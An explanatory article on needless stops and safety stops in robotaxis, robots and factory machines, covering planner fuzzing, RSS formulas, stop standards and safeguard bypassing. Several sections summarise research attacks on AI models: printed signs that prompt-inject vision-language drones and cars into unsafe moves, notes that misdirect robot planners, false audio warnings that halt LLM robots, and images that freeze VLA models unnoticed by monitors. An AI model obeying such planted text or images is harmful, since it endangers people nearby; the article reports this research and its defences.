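Robotaxi companies keep their planners secret, so when a car stops for no obvious reason, outsiders can usually only guess why, as they did with the cones in San Francisco. But the code for Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and its rival Autoware is public. Wan and colleagues searched that code for ways harmless objects could make a planner stop the car or abandon a necessary manoeuvre. Their 2022 paper was the first systematic search for excess caution in driving planners. Earlier security research had mostly studied how to trick a car's sensors, and earlier tests of planners had looked for overly aggressive driving.

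The paper is now partly out of date. It covers hand-written planners from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and an Autoware version of the same period. In 2022 its authors could still dismiss planners that learn from data as experimental, which nobody could do today.

### Telling an unneeded stop from a needed one

A test program can easily recognise a collision. An unneeded stop is harder, because the program has to know that driving on would have been safe. Wan and colleagues wrote the property they wanted to test as a logical rule:

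it is safe to drive → the car does not stop.

The first half is the difficult part. Wan and colleagues considered only scenes where ordinary driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, leave little room for argument, instead of trying to measure the safety of any scene a car might meet. They specified a driving task, limits on what the surrounding objects may do, and the decision the planner should stick to. If the task is to follow a lane, for example, stationary objects must be completely off the road, pedestrians must be off it and not heading towards it, and other vehicles must be following the car or using lanes it doesn't need. The car should keep driving in such a scene, so a stop counts as a flaw.

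These limits exclude direct blocking, which the study does not count as a flaw. They also exclude many stops that a human driver would find silly, such as stopping for an empty bag in the lane. The search could therefore find only part of the needless caution in these planners, but the limits make the cases it did find harder to dispute.

The tests gave each planner the exact position and size of every object, so that perception errors could not cause the stop. On a real road, measurements and predictions are uncertain, and a safety buffer exists partly to cover that uncertainty, so a stop that was needless in the tests may be reasonable there. This justifies a brief stop better than an indefinite one, because a waiting car keeps receiving new measurements.

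### How the search worked

Wan and colleagues built a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it malfunction. Purely random inputs work badly on a planner because its output is almost always to keep driving. When the output does change, it switches straight to stopping, so there are no intermediate results to show whether the search is getting closer.

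Their tool, PlanFuzz, analyzes the planner's code instead. A hand-written planner decides by comparing numbers, such as the space available and the space the car needs. PlanFuzz measures how close each comparison is to making the car stop. It keeps the scenes that come closest, randomly changes their objects and tests them again. If a change breaks the limits on objects, PlanFuzz adjusts the scene to meet them before running the planner, so it tests only scenes in which the car ought to go.

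The starting scenes came from 40 simulated drives in eight kinds of traffic situation, from following a lane to parking. To see which parts of the tool mattered, the team removed them one at a time and ran each version ten times:

| Search method | Average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Full tool | 46 seconds |
| Without the measure of closeness | 208 seconds |
| Without enforcing the limits on objects | 165 seconds |
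| Standard fuzzer with neither | Found none in 24 hours |

The comparison somewhat favors the full tool, because the team ran it on starting scenes where that tool had already succeeded. Most of the time in the second row also comes from a single flaw, which took 21 minutes to find instead of under three. The standard fuzzer's failure is more informative, because it suggests that routine software testing, which mainly catches crashes and memory errors, would have missed all of these flaws.

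### Nine flaws and one probable coding error

Wan and colleagues found nine flaws, and every planner had some. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination. Seven of those could stop it permanently, and the other made it give up a necessary lane change. The ninth caused an emergency stop. The team found the seven Apollo flaws in both versions it tested, and also in version 6.0, then the latest. Autoware had only two of the nine, but the team tested it only on following a lane, so the lower count doesn't show that it is the better system.

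Most of the flaws had one of two causes. Three came from safety buffers. A planner adds a buffer to an object's outline and treats the whole area as occupied, so a harmless object can block space it doesn't fill. Five came from wrong guesses about what other road users intended. The planner treated people or vehicles as if they were about to get in its way or were waiting to go first, when they were doing neither.

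Only one of the nine flaws was probably a coding error, which an ordinary patch could fix. The other eight came from settings or logic that engineers had made cautious. The cause matters more than the number of flaws, because a patch that removes a cautious stop may also make the car less safe. Shrinking a buffer makes the car stop less often for roadside rubbish, but also makes it pass closer to things it has measured badly. Wan and colleagues point out that the existing values may already be carefully tuned. Outsiders who see only the needless stops can't tell how many accidents the same settings prevent.

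The team suggested varying the margin with circumstances, especially speed, since a slow car needs less room. They left the design to later work because it would have to account for the vehicle, the road and the traffic at once. They also suggested that software could learn to detect suspicious arrangements of objects. That seems less promising because, as noted earlier, a real hazard can look the same as a prank.

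A planner with a cautious setting can still avoid a permanent stop. It could keep its full buffer for the first few seconds, then creep forward or request remote assistance if nothing changes.

### What the study could not establish

The team tested three of the flaws in simulations that ran the complete driving software, including perception and control. In one simulation, the car was still stopped on a clear road after about half an hour, and the team confirmed from the code that it would never have moved.

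The evidence from a real car is more limited. For safety, a person drove the car along a marked lane in a parking lot, although a 2022 press release from UC Irvine, where most of the team worked, describes a course built "to test the reactions of driverless cars". The team then ran the recorded sensor data through Autoware, whose planner produced a decision to stop at every moment of the recording. So real sensor data can trigger the flaw, but no driverless car stopped for a roadside object in this study.

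The method also needs the source code, so Wan and colleagues could not check whether commercial planners are as cautious as they suspect. Baidu runs the Apollo Go robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan, but the study does not show that those cars use the same planning code as the public version. Even with open code, a search that finds no flaws does not rule them out, because a flaw may appear only on a type of road that the starting scenes left out.

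Neither Baidu nor the Autoware developers seem to have responded to the findings in public.

### Stops that protect nobody

Some needless stops are easy to remove. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of Apollo 7.0 in 20,635 simulated scenes with one other vehicle nearby. They looked for collisions, cars that stood still too long and failed missions. They found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour and traced them to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. In at least 156 of the cases, the car would not move.

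In one group of cases, the car stopped correctly at a stop sign, but a change of route at the wrong moment erased the planner's record of what it was doing. The code that would have released the car no longer ran, so it waited forever, which protected nobody. Kim and colleagues patched four causes, which accounted for 186 of the 520 cases, and saw no side effects in later tests. This partly answers the worry that every fix makes the car less safe. But they warn that changing how the planner optimises its path could make it fail in situations it now handles well. Other causes would take substantial work to fix because the software lacks a necessary function. For example, Apollo's documentation describes a way for the car to find another route after a long standstill, but the code does not contain it.

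In the same tests, the car failed to make a necessary emergency stop in 54 cases and failed to pull over properly in another 103. A planner can evidently stop too readily in traffic and still be bad at stopping when it has to. Kim and colleagues did not test stationary objects at the roadside, so their results do not show whether Baidu had fixed the flaws from 2022.

### Planners that learn from data

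Newer systems often replace some or all of the hand-written rules with a model that learns to drive from examples. Such a model has no buffer that an engineer can look up, and PlanFuzz would have no readable comparisons to measure. Wan and colleagues thought that their search could instead follow gradients, which show how much, and in which direction, a small change in each input would change the model's output.

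Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four hand-written systems with four learned ones. They used a car's acceleration and braking, rather than a driver's handbook, to calculate the tightest gap in traffic it could safely use. If a car takes a tight gap but waits at an easier one, its caution is inconsistent and therefore needless. They write that tests rarely look for needless caution, and that a car can pass a safety test just by stopping unnecessarily.

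Apollo was inconsistently cautious in 12.7% of the tests where it had to merge at a yield sign. The learned systems did not show this fault, but two of them, MILE and Transfuser, never changed lane in the lane-change tests, and neither did Autoware. Yet Transfuser was far too bold when crossing at yield signs, where it misjudged when to go in 71.5% of tests. Engineers therefore can't treat a learned system's caution as a single setting that is too high or too low.

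The learned systems also reacted to things that should not have mattered. LMDrive merged safely ahead of an approaching car, but waited when Li and colleagues added a second car behind the first, even though the second car did not make the merge more dangerous. This closely resembles the flaws of 2022, although it cannot be traced to a line of code. Learned behaviour may also vary when a test is repeated. In a companion study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ran each test five times because the simulated sensor data varied slightly. One test of the InterFuser system produced four different verdicts in five runs. Seeing such a system drive on once is therefore weak evidence that it will do so again.

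Training a driving system to stop less can also make it collide more. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) includes a simulated trial on 36 routes. The car completed 22 routes and had 10 collisions when the system's scoring rewarded progress, compared with 15 routes and two collisions when it didn't. Another component, which checks whether a proposed path is feasible, increased completions and reduced collisions. Without it, the car completed 20 routes and had 17 collisions.

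Hand-written planners have not disappeared either. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) gave 16 textbook planners the same perception data as a well-known learned system in a realistic simulator. Nine scored higher than the learned system's own planner, with the largest gains around standing and oncoming cars. Choosing a safety buffer by hand is therefore still a current problem.

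### A formula for enough caution

Tests can find needless caution, but engineers can't use them to determine how much caution is enough. The main attempt to settle that by principle was *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, then a division of Intel. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines in formulas what a car must do to avoid causing a crash. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a logical analysis of the model, treats it as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with a permission to drive assertively. The permission limits caution, because a car that meets the model's requirements has no reason, within the model, to hold back further.

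The rule for following another car starts from a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes at a rate it can be sure of achieving. Let *v* be the speed of the car behind, *u* the speed of the car in front and *r* the reaction time. The car behind accelerates at up to *a* and then brakes at *b*, while the car in front brakes at up to *B*. The required gap is

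*v* × *r* + ½ × *a* × *r*² + (*v* + *a* × *r*)² / (2 × *b*) − *u*² / (2 × *B*),

or zero if that comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the car behind covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. With any smaller gap, the bad case ends in a collision.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. The car behind takes half a second to react, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 = 39.75 metres to stop. If the car in front may brake at 8 m/s², it needs about 14.1 metres, so the required gap is 39.75 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres. If the car in front can brake at no more than 6 m/s², it needs 18.75 metres, so the required gap falls to 21.0 metres.

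The extra 4.7 metres come entirely from an assumption about how hard the car in front can brake, since the road, the sensors and the car behind are the same in both answers. The gap is 11.6 metres if the designer assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than 4 m/s², and the full 39.75 metres if the designer assumes that it might stop instantly.

The formula also gives the kind of variable margin that Wan and colleagues wanted. At 5 metres per second, with the other values as in the first example, the gap falls from 25.7 metres to 5.7. The model has a similar rule for sideways distances. By the same reasoning, a car passing a stationary object at the roadside would need little more than room for its own steering and measurement errors, because the object does not accelerate. The margin for a pedestrian is harder to set, because the designer again has to assume how suddenly the person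 might step out.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to show that the rule for following another car prevents collisions with that car. The proof relies on assumptions about drivers and cannot show that real drivers meet them. *Algorithmic Ethics* likewise says that the model's guarantee of zero accidents depends on all cars following the rules.

### Who chooses the assumptions

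In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists a minimum set of "reasonably foreseeable" assumptions about how other road users move. Any safety model for an automated car has to take these assumptions into account. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) shows how a designer might apply the standard. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal defined traffic scenarios, worked out which movements mattered for safety in each, and used recordings of real traffic to set limits on those movements.

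According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard contains no procedure for checking whether a car conforms and does not prescribe how the car itself should behave. Nor does it guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe around each other. In the example, a manufacturer would have to account for hard braking by the car in front. Unless a regulator stepped in, it could still choose between 6 and 8 m/s² itself, and that choice also affects everyone who drives behind its cars.

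Assumptions drawn from ordinary traffic describe people who mostly want to get where they are going, and may not fit a hostile driver. If a car keeps the 21.0-metre gap and the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the gap is up to 4.7 metres too short. The fallback in RSS is to avoid the crash with another manoeuvre, if a safe one exists. The designer could also plan for the worst any driver might do, but the car would then keep the larger gap behind everybody. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which explains the model to a general audience, acknowledges that a car can be certainly safe and still not very useful. It describes the parameters as the way a society balances safety and usefulness.

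A person can hold up a car without violating any of RSS's assumptions. Someone standing still in front of it stays within every limit on speed and acceleration, and the model rightly requires the car to stay put. RSS can show that a buffer is wider than necessary, which would help with some of the flaws from 2022, but it offers much less against the direct blocking that Wan and colleagues excluded. After 30 episodes in Denver, Waymo can reasonably foresee that someone will block its cars again, but assumptions about how fast people move or brake can't determine how long a car should wait for them to leave.

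## Images that make a machine brake or stop acting

Wan and colleagues studied planners that stop needlessly even when they are given the correct position of every object. Other researchers have interfered with an earlier stage, the machine's perception. If a car's software detects a pedestrian who isn't there, braking is a sensible response, and a smaller safety buffer would not prevent it. Some newer robots have no separate planner and use a single trained model to turn camera images into movement. A misleading image can make such a robot stand still even though no part of its software has classified the situation as dangerous.

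### Projected pedestrians and road signs

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Ben Nassi and colleagues, showed that two driver-assistance products then on sale mistook flat images for real objects. The team reports that a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked for a projected picture of a pedestrian and stopped suddenly in the middle of a road because of a road sign hidden in a video advertisement. The other product, the Mobileye 630, gave its driver false notifications. An earlier report with the same title, also from 2020, states that projected images could make a car steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

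The researchers needed no access to either product's software. An object detector learns from pictures of real things, and a projected pedestrian has much the same outline and colours as a real one. A current robotaxi might do better, because its laser scanners can detect that a projection has no depth.

The team's proposed defence, GhostBusters, uses four small neural networks to check a detected object's light, surroundings, surface and depth, then combines their outputs. It recognised 99.4% of the fakes without rejecting anything real. Avoiding false rejections matters more than the detection rate, because a car that dismisses a real stop sign as a projection fails to stop. But the test used recorded images of road signs, far fewer than a fleet passes in a day, and it did not cover pedestrians, where a false rejection could kill someone.

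### Robots that stop acting

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces the robot's movements directly. Many of these models choose movements from a list of codes, one after another, much as the language model behind a chatbot chooses small pieces of text. The model also needs a way to signal that it has finished or that the robot should pause, because otherwise the arm would keep moving after the bowl was on the plate.

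*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that altered camera images could make a model give this signal before the task was finished. The robot then stays still even if it receives a new instruction, because the model processes the instruction with the same image and gives the signal again.

The researchers tested three open-source models on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household chores. They paired each altered image with a task instruction and measured the share of images that consistently paralyzed the model. For comparison, they tried images with random noise.

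| Model | Altered images that froze it | Images with random noise that froze it |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 95.4% | 8.3% |
| π0 | 59.8% | 0.0% |

The average across the three models is 76.2%, with results for individual task sets ranging from 41.1% for π0 to 98.4% for OpenVLA. The noise results suggest that ordinary camera faults would seldom freeze SpatialVLA or π0. OpenVLA froze on about one noisy image in twelve, which would be a reliability problem even without an attack.

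All these rates come from simulation. The researchers had full access to each model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, though they could not see or change the user's instruction. This attack would be harder against a model whose weights are kept private than against an open-source model, whose weights anyone can download. Wang and colleagues leave to later work both tests in real surroundings and attacks without access to the weights.

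They also argue that a freeze is unusually stable. An attack that makes an arm move wrongly can undo itself by changing the camera's view, whereas a frozen robot keeps looking at the same scene. This is plausible for an arm alone at a bench, but in a busy kitchen people and objects would keep changing the view. The success rate counts images rather than minutes of lost work, so it can't show how long a freeze there would last.

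### Why a freeze is not a safety stop

A robotaxi that stops at a row of cones has detected a possible danger. It can flash its lights and request remote assistance, and its designers can adjust how readily it stops. A frozen model's inaction does not come from an assessment of danger, so changing the threshold in the stopping rule would have no effect.

Wang and colleagues point out that safety monitors may miss a frozen robot because it may look as if it is on standby or has finished its task, so help may come late.

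The robot may also be in an unsafe position when it stops. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks on availability, warns that a robot that stalls or acts late can collide with something or drop what it is carrying. The survey calls freezing a "denial of action" and separates it from attacks that slow a model down by adding computation. A monitor that looks for an unusual computing load would therefore probably miss a freeze.

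Many existing safeguards check a robot's movements just before it makes them. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), another survey, considers this sensible but insufficient, because the check may detect a problem only after the robot has become less available. If the robot has frozen, there may be no movement to check. A separate program that compared the scene with the assigned task could detect that the bowl was still on the counter and alert someone, though it would also raise some false alarms when a robot was waiting for good reason. Wang and colleagues did not test this or any other defence.

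### Defences tested on robot arms

Other teams have tested defences against images that make these models fail at their tasks, which is a broader problem than freezing. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not require knowing how the model is built, and a defence against it. In LIBERO simulations, the attack substantially increased the failure rate, and the defence reversed much of that increase.

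Two studies from November 2026 used physical robot arms. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained to resist attacks on some tasks could pass that resistance on to a model specialised in others. This would save engineers from repeating the training for every new job. With printed images in view, the defence raised the arm's average success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%, but the arm still failed too often to be of much use.

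*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports a better result from a smaller test. An arm running OpenVLA had to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 under attack. When the defence was switched on, it detected all 20 attacks, and the arm completed 16 of the tasks.

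Twenty trials of one task can't establish that detection is reliable. A detector that missed one attack in eight would still catch all 20 about 7% of the time. Both physical studies measured completed tasks, so they don't show whether the same defences would get a frozen robot moving again.

### Signs that a machine takes as orders

The images in those studies need not mean anything to a person, but a machine that processes language can also go wrong because of a sign that anyone could read. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that gets a language model to set aside its original instructions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) explains that people had thought of this as a problem only with text entered into a computer.

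Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested such images on machines that choose their next action with a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together. The researchers could query the models but had no access to their weights. They assumed that an attacker would know the robot's standing instructions, which companies sometimes publish or leak.

In a simulator, a drone making an emergency landing always chose the safe roof when there was no misleading sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of flights when there was one. The team also used recorded street scenes to test whether it could make a driving agent give commands such as stop, turn and go. An agent using GPT-4o gave the command the team wanted 81.8% of the time.

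The physical test placed an obstacle in front of a small robot car, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o issued a command to proceed in more than 80% of cases with a printed sign in view and about 4% without one. The other model, InternVL, did so in roughly half of cases with a sign and 17% without one. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned a possible collision, then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. The same weakness can therefore cause a missed stop as well as an unneeded one.

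*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of robots that work in teams, fed the text of signs directly to the language models instead of using a camera. It describes its success rates as an upper bound because a real camera may misread a sign or fail to notice it. None of these studies tested a robot or vehicle on sale to the public.

### What it costs to ignore the writing

Burbano and colleagues suggest several defences but did not test them, and they explain the limits of the obvious ones. A household robot could accept orders only from the people who live there, but a car on a public street has no list of approved people. A car that ignored all writing would also ignore a road worker's sign.

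Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) measured some defences in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a real robot's workspace with printed notes in it and asked three models to plan how to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. The robot did not move, and an attack counted as successful if the plan picked the wrong item or put an item in the wrong basket, so the study did not test whether the notes could make a robot stop. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers queried all three models without using their weights.

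Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene prevented nearly all the attacks that had otherwise succeeded on Gemini and all of those on Qwen, but only about three quarters of those on GPT-4o. Having the same model check the plan in a separate query prevented 85% to 100%. Covering all text in the image before the model saw it prevented every attack, and this did not hurt the robot's performance because the sorting task did not require reading. But a robot that fetches medicines has to read the labels, so covering them would make it useless or dangerous.

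In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note, so an engineer reading the log could usually find the cause. A frozen vision-language-action model might leave no such explanation.

### False warnings and real ones

A false warning can also trigger a robot's safety response. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied this with spoken warnings rather than images. They gave four language models simulated scenes from a home robot's working day, along with a transcript of what its microphone had supposedly picked up. They had no access to the models' internals and used no physical robot.

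Without a defence, the models halted in response to 9.6% to 40.4% of single warnings, and the rate reached 98.3% in the most effective condition. Without a warning, they stopped in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of one model from which other developers had removed the safety training. It halted almost exactly as often, so the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

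They then tested seven sets of written instructions for the models, ranging from trusting all audio to distrusting all of it. With the most effective warnings, distrusting all audio cut the average halt rate from 67.6% to 11.7%, but each of the four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model seldom halted under this instruction yet still failed to continue its work in 98% of trials, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings. That model often stalled without any warning too, so the attack accounts for only part of the 98%.

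The invented figures used earlier for a small delivery robot show why distrusting all audio is a poor trade-off. Suppose an unneeded stop does 100 units of harm, a missed stop does 10,000, and a robot that trusts audio heeds every real warning. Distrusting all audio prevents an average of 0.56 of an unneeded stop per false warning, or about 56 units of harm, but adds about 9,300 units per real warning. It is worthwhile only if the robot hears more than about 166 false warnings for every real one.

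Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before the words reach the language model, and leaving safety decisions to separate hardware or software. They did not test either measure. But a robot that listens only to registered voices would ignore a visitor shouting that it was about to hit someone. They also note that anyone close enough to play a false warning could instead unplug the robot or stand in its way.

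## Safety stops on factory robots and humanoids

Factories already follow Steinberg and Gal's advice to leave safety decisions to separate hardware as standard practice. An industrial robot usually has an independent safety controller that can stop it whatever its task software is doing. The controller's designers have to balance missed stops against unneeded ones, just as a robotaxi company does. They can draw on decades of standards about how a machine should stop, and on surveys of what workers do when safeguards get in their way.

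### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* distinguishes them by what happens to the power:

- A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it.
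- A category 2 stop brakes the machine under control and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest working parts. But each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 stops can wear out the brakes and advises using them only when unavoidable.

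After a category 0 or 1 stop, the power is off and someone has to restart the robot. After a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered and hold the arm in place, so it can resume almost immediately. A powered arm could still move if its controls failed, so the safety controller has to keep checking that the arm isn't moving.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. A safety device triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when someone breaks the beams of a light curtain across the entrance to a robot's work area. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, already required every robot to have at least one protective stop function, according to the OPC Foundation.

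*Robot stopping functions*, a chapter of a robot manual, says that an emergency stop must not replace other safeguards. An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button, and the person in danger may be unable to do either.

Universal Robots uses category 1 for emergency stops and category 2 for protective stops. If the robot exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, it makes a category 1 or 0 stop. Using category 2 for protective stops keeps the most common stops short, since people may walk up to a robot many times a day but faults should be rare.

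An emergency stop lasts until someone releases the button, and the machine must then stay still until a person deliberately restarts it. A protective stop can end automatically if the sensors confirm that everyone has left the danger area. If someone could walk through a light curtain and stand undetected behind it, the stop has to last until a person has checked the area and pressed reset. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes a robot arm that resumes work after a protective stop when the user nudges it, provided the arm is in a zone set up for working with people.

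A manual reset prevents the machine from restarting while someone is inside the guarded area, but it makes every unneeded stop last until a person arrives. In a factory, that person is usually a few steps away, unlike a robotaxi's roadside crew.

### Slowing down as a person approaches

A robot that halted whenever anyone came near would waste a lot of working time. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes an alternative called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows as a person approaches and halts only if they get too close. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, this method came from ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for collaborative robots that the new edition has absorbed. The new edition also specifies the robot's safety functions in much more detail. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required functions, compared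 with only a few in the 2011 edition.

"Too close" depends on how long the robot takes to stop. For a fixed safeguard such as a light curtain, another standard, ISO 13855, gives the minimum distance *S* between the curtain and the danger as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*.

*K* is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for someone walking. *T* is the time from detection to standstill, and *C* is an allowance for how far a hand or arm could reach through the curtain before it detects them. If *C* is 0.1 metres, a robot that stops in 0.4 seconds needs 0.64 + 0.1 = 0.74 metres, and one that takes a second needs 1.7 metres.

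Speed and separation monitoring applies similar reasoning continuously and also accounts for the robot's own movement. A slower robot stops in less time and distance, so people can safely come closer to it. Better brakes also shorten the stopping distance, which reduces injuries and means that fewer passers-by trigger unneeded stops.

### Combining sensors

If one sensor is too unreliable, a designer can add others and decide how many must detect a danger before the machine stops. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 2% of cases where there is no danger, and the sensors' errors are unrelated.

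| The machine stops when | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor fires | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two sensors fires | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both of two sensors fire | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| At least two of three sensors fire | 0.03% | 0.12% |

If either sensor can stop the machine, it misses a danger only when both sensors do, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01. But it avoids a false alarm only when both stay quiet, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.98². Requiring both sensors to fire reverses the effect. With three sensors, the machine misses a danger if any two of them miss it or all three do:

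3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Suppose a machine faces 1,000 harmless situations in a shift. It will stop needlessly about 40 times if either of two sensors can stop it, but only about once if two of three must detect a danger. The two-of-three rule also misses far fewer dangers than a single sensor. Extra sensors can therefore reduce both kinds of error, unlike a change in the stopping threshold, but three sensors cost three times as much as one.

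### What sensors have in common

All of this depends on the sensors' errors being unrelated, but real sensors share power supplies, dust and bad light. Safety engineers allow for shared causes when they calculate how often duplicated equipment will fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study by engineers at Siemens, uses a factor of 10%, which assumes that one failure in ten affects both channels at once.

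That factor is for equipment failures, but applying it to the sensors' errors gives a rough idea of the effect. If either of two sensors can stop the machine, the machine misses about 0.11% of dangers instead of 0.01%. If two of three sensors must agree before it stops, the false alarm rate rises from 0.12% to about 0.30%. The extra sensors are still worthwhile, but much less so than they appear in the table.

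If someone deliberately puts a harmless object in the machine's way, a camera, a radar and a laser scanner will all correctly detect the same object. If the machine treats any such object as a danger, it stops under all four rules in the table, and adding a fourth or fifth sensor would make no difference. The 0.12% figure is for random errors, so we can't use it to predict how often people will obstruct the machine on purpose.

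Using different kinds of sensors helps against a cue that misleads only one kind, such as a projected pedestrian. But a machine that stops only when both its laser scanner and its camera detect an obstacle will miss real dangers that only the camera detects. Factories mostly avoid the problem by keeping strangers out, which a robotaxi company can't do on a public street.

### Safeguards that workers bypass

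People inside a factory can defeat its safeguards too, usually to keep a machine running. Germany's statutory insurers for workplace injuries kept finding disabled safeguards when they investigated accidents, but didn't know how common this was or why people did it. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes a two-part study that two of the insurers' research institutes ran to find out.

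In the first part, 940 workplace safety experts filled in a two-page questionnaire. They estimated that 14% of protective devices in metalworking companies were permanently bypassed and another 23% temporarily. In the second part, the insurers' technical inspectors analysed 202 actual cases and asked the machines' operators for their views. The operators rated the danger much lower than the inspectors did. Bypassing a device let operators work faster, and often nobody had suffered any consequences for it.

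The combined 37% is an average of experts' estimates. It refers to devices, but the insurers applied it to "all stationary industrial machines" in a press release that is now on the website of their umbrella organisation, DGUV.

The insurers ran another survey between 2020 and 2022, with 839 respondents. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports an estimate that safeguards were bypassed on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The total was 39.6% in woodworking and metalworking companies. Comparing the two surveys can't show whether bypassing has become less common, because the first covered devices and the second covered machines. The insurers also recruited people for the second survey through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted those who already cared about the problem. Most respondents (57.3%) thought bypassing had declined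 over the previous ten years, and 18.5% thought it had increased.

About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by bypassing at a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes a figure of about 10,000 injuries a year to this survey, but the survey did not count injuries. Managers' attitudes seem to matter a lot. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 17.9% where they didn't. More than one respondent in five had seen the manufacturer's own staff bypass a safeguard while installing or servicing a machine.

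### Whether frequent stops are to blame

Both surveys covered the work people were doing when they bypassed a safeguard, but neither measured how often the safeguard had stopped the machine needlessly before then. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents said bypassing was most frequent during work to find or clear a fault, and about half named setting up or repairing the machine. These jobs often require someone to watch the moving machine up close, which a closed guard prevents. Lüken and colleagues found that some maintenance was impossible without bypassing a safeguard.

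Only 14.9% of respondents said that light barriers and similar devices, which stop the machine when they detect a person, were often or permanently bypassed, while 45.4% said so of movable guards. DGUV says this is because people find the detection devices less of a hindrance. So the surveys are good evidence that people bypass safeguards that get in their way, but only indirect evidence about false alarms.

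Even a little bypassing can cancel out the benefit of a cautious setting. The machine that stops when either of two sensors fires misses 0.01% of dangers but stops needlessly 40 times a shift. If this annoys workers enough that they permanently disable the sensors on one machine in ten, the share in the later survey, those machines miss every danger and the average miss rate across all the machines rises to about 10%. The two-out-of-three version is less cautious on paper, but if workers leave its sensors on because it stops only once a shift, it misses just 0.03%.

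Lüken and colleagues wanted standards to address the problem, including EN 1088, the European standard on interlocks, which stop a machine when someone opens its guard. ISO 14119 replaced EN 1088 in 2013 and requires designers to consider whether users will have a reason to bypass an interlock. Designers must try to remove any such reason, for example by adding a slow, safe mode for setting up the machine. If a reason remains, they must also make the interlock harder to bypass. DGUV offers a scoring matrix for estimating the incentive to bypass an interlock.

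Robotaxi standards have nothing quite like this, perhaps because the company, not the passenger, controls how cautious a robotaxi is. If its cars stop too often, the company will be tempted to make them less cautious, and it may not know which stops were preventing accidents.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power is a good last resort only if the machine is harmless without it. A humanoid robot that loses power mid-step falls over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by an IEEE study group, gives the average weight of current humanoids as 66 kg and warns that one could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath. Locking the joints doesn't solve this, because the robot may be off balance when they lock.

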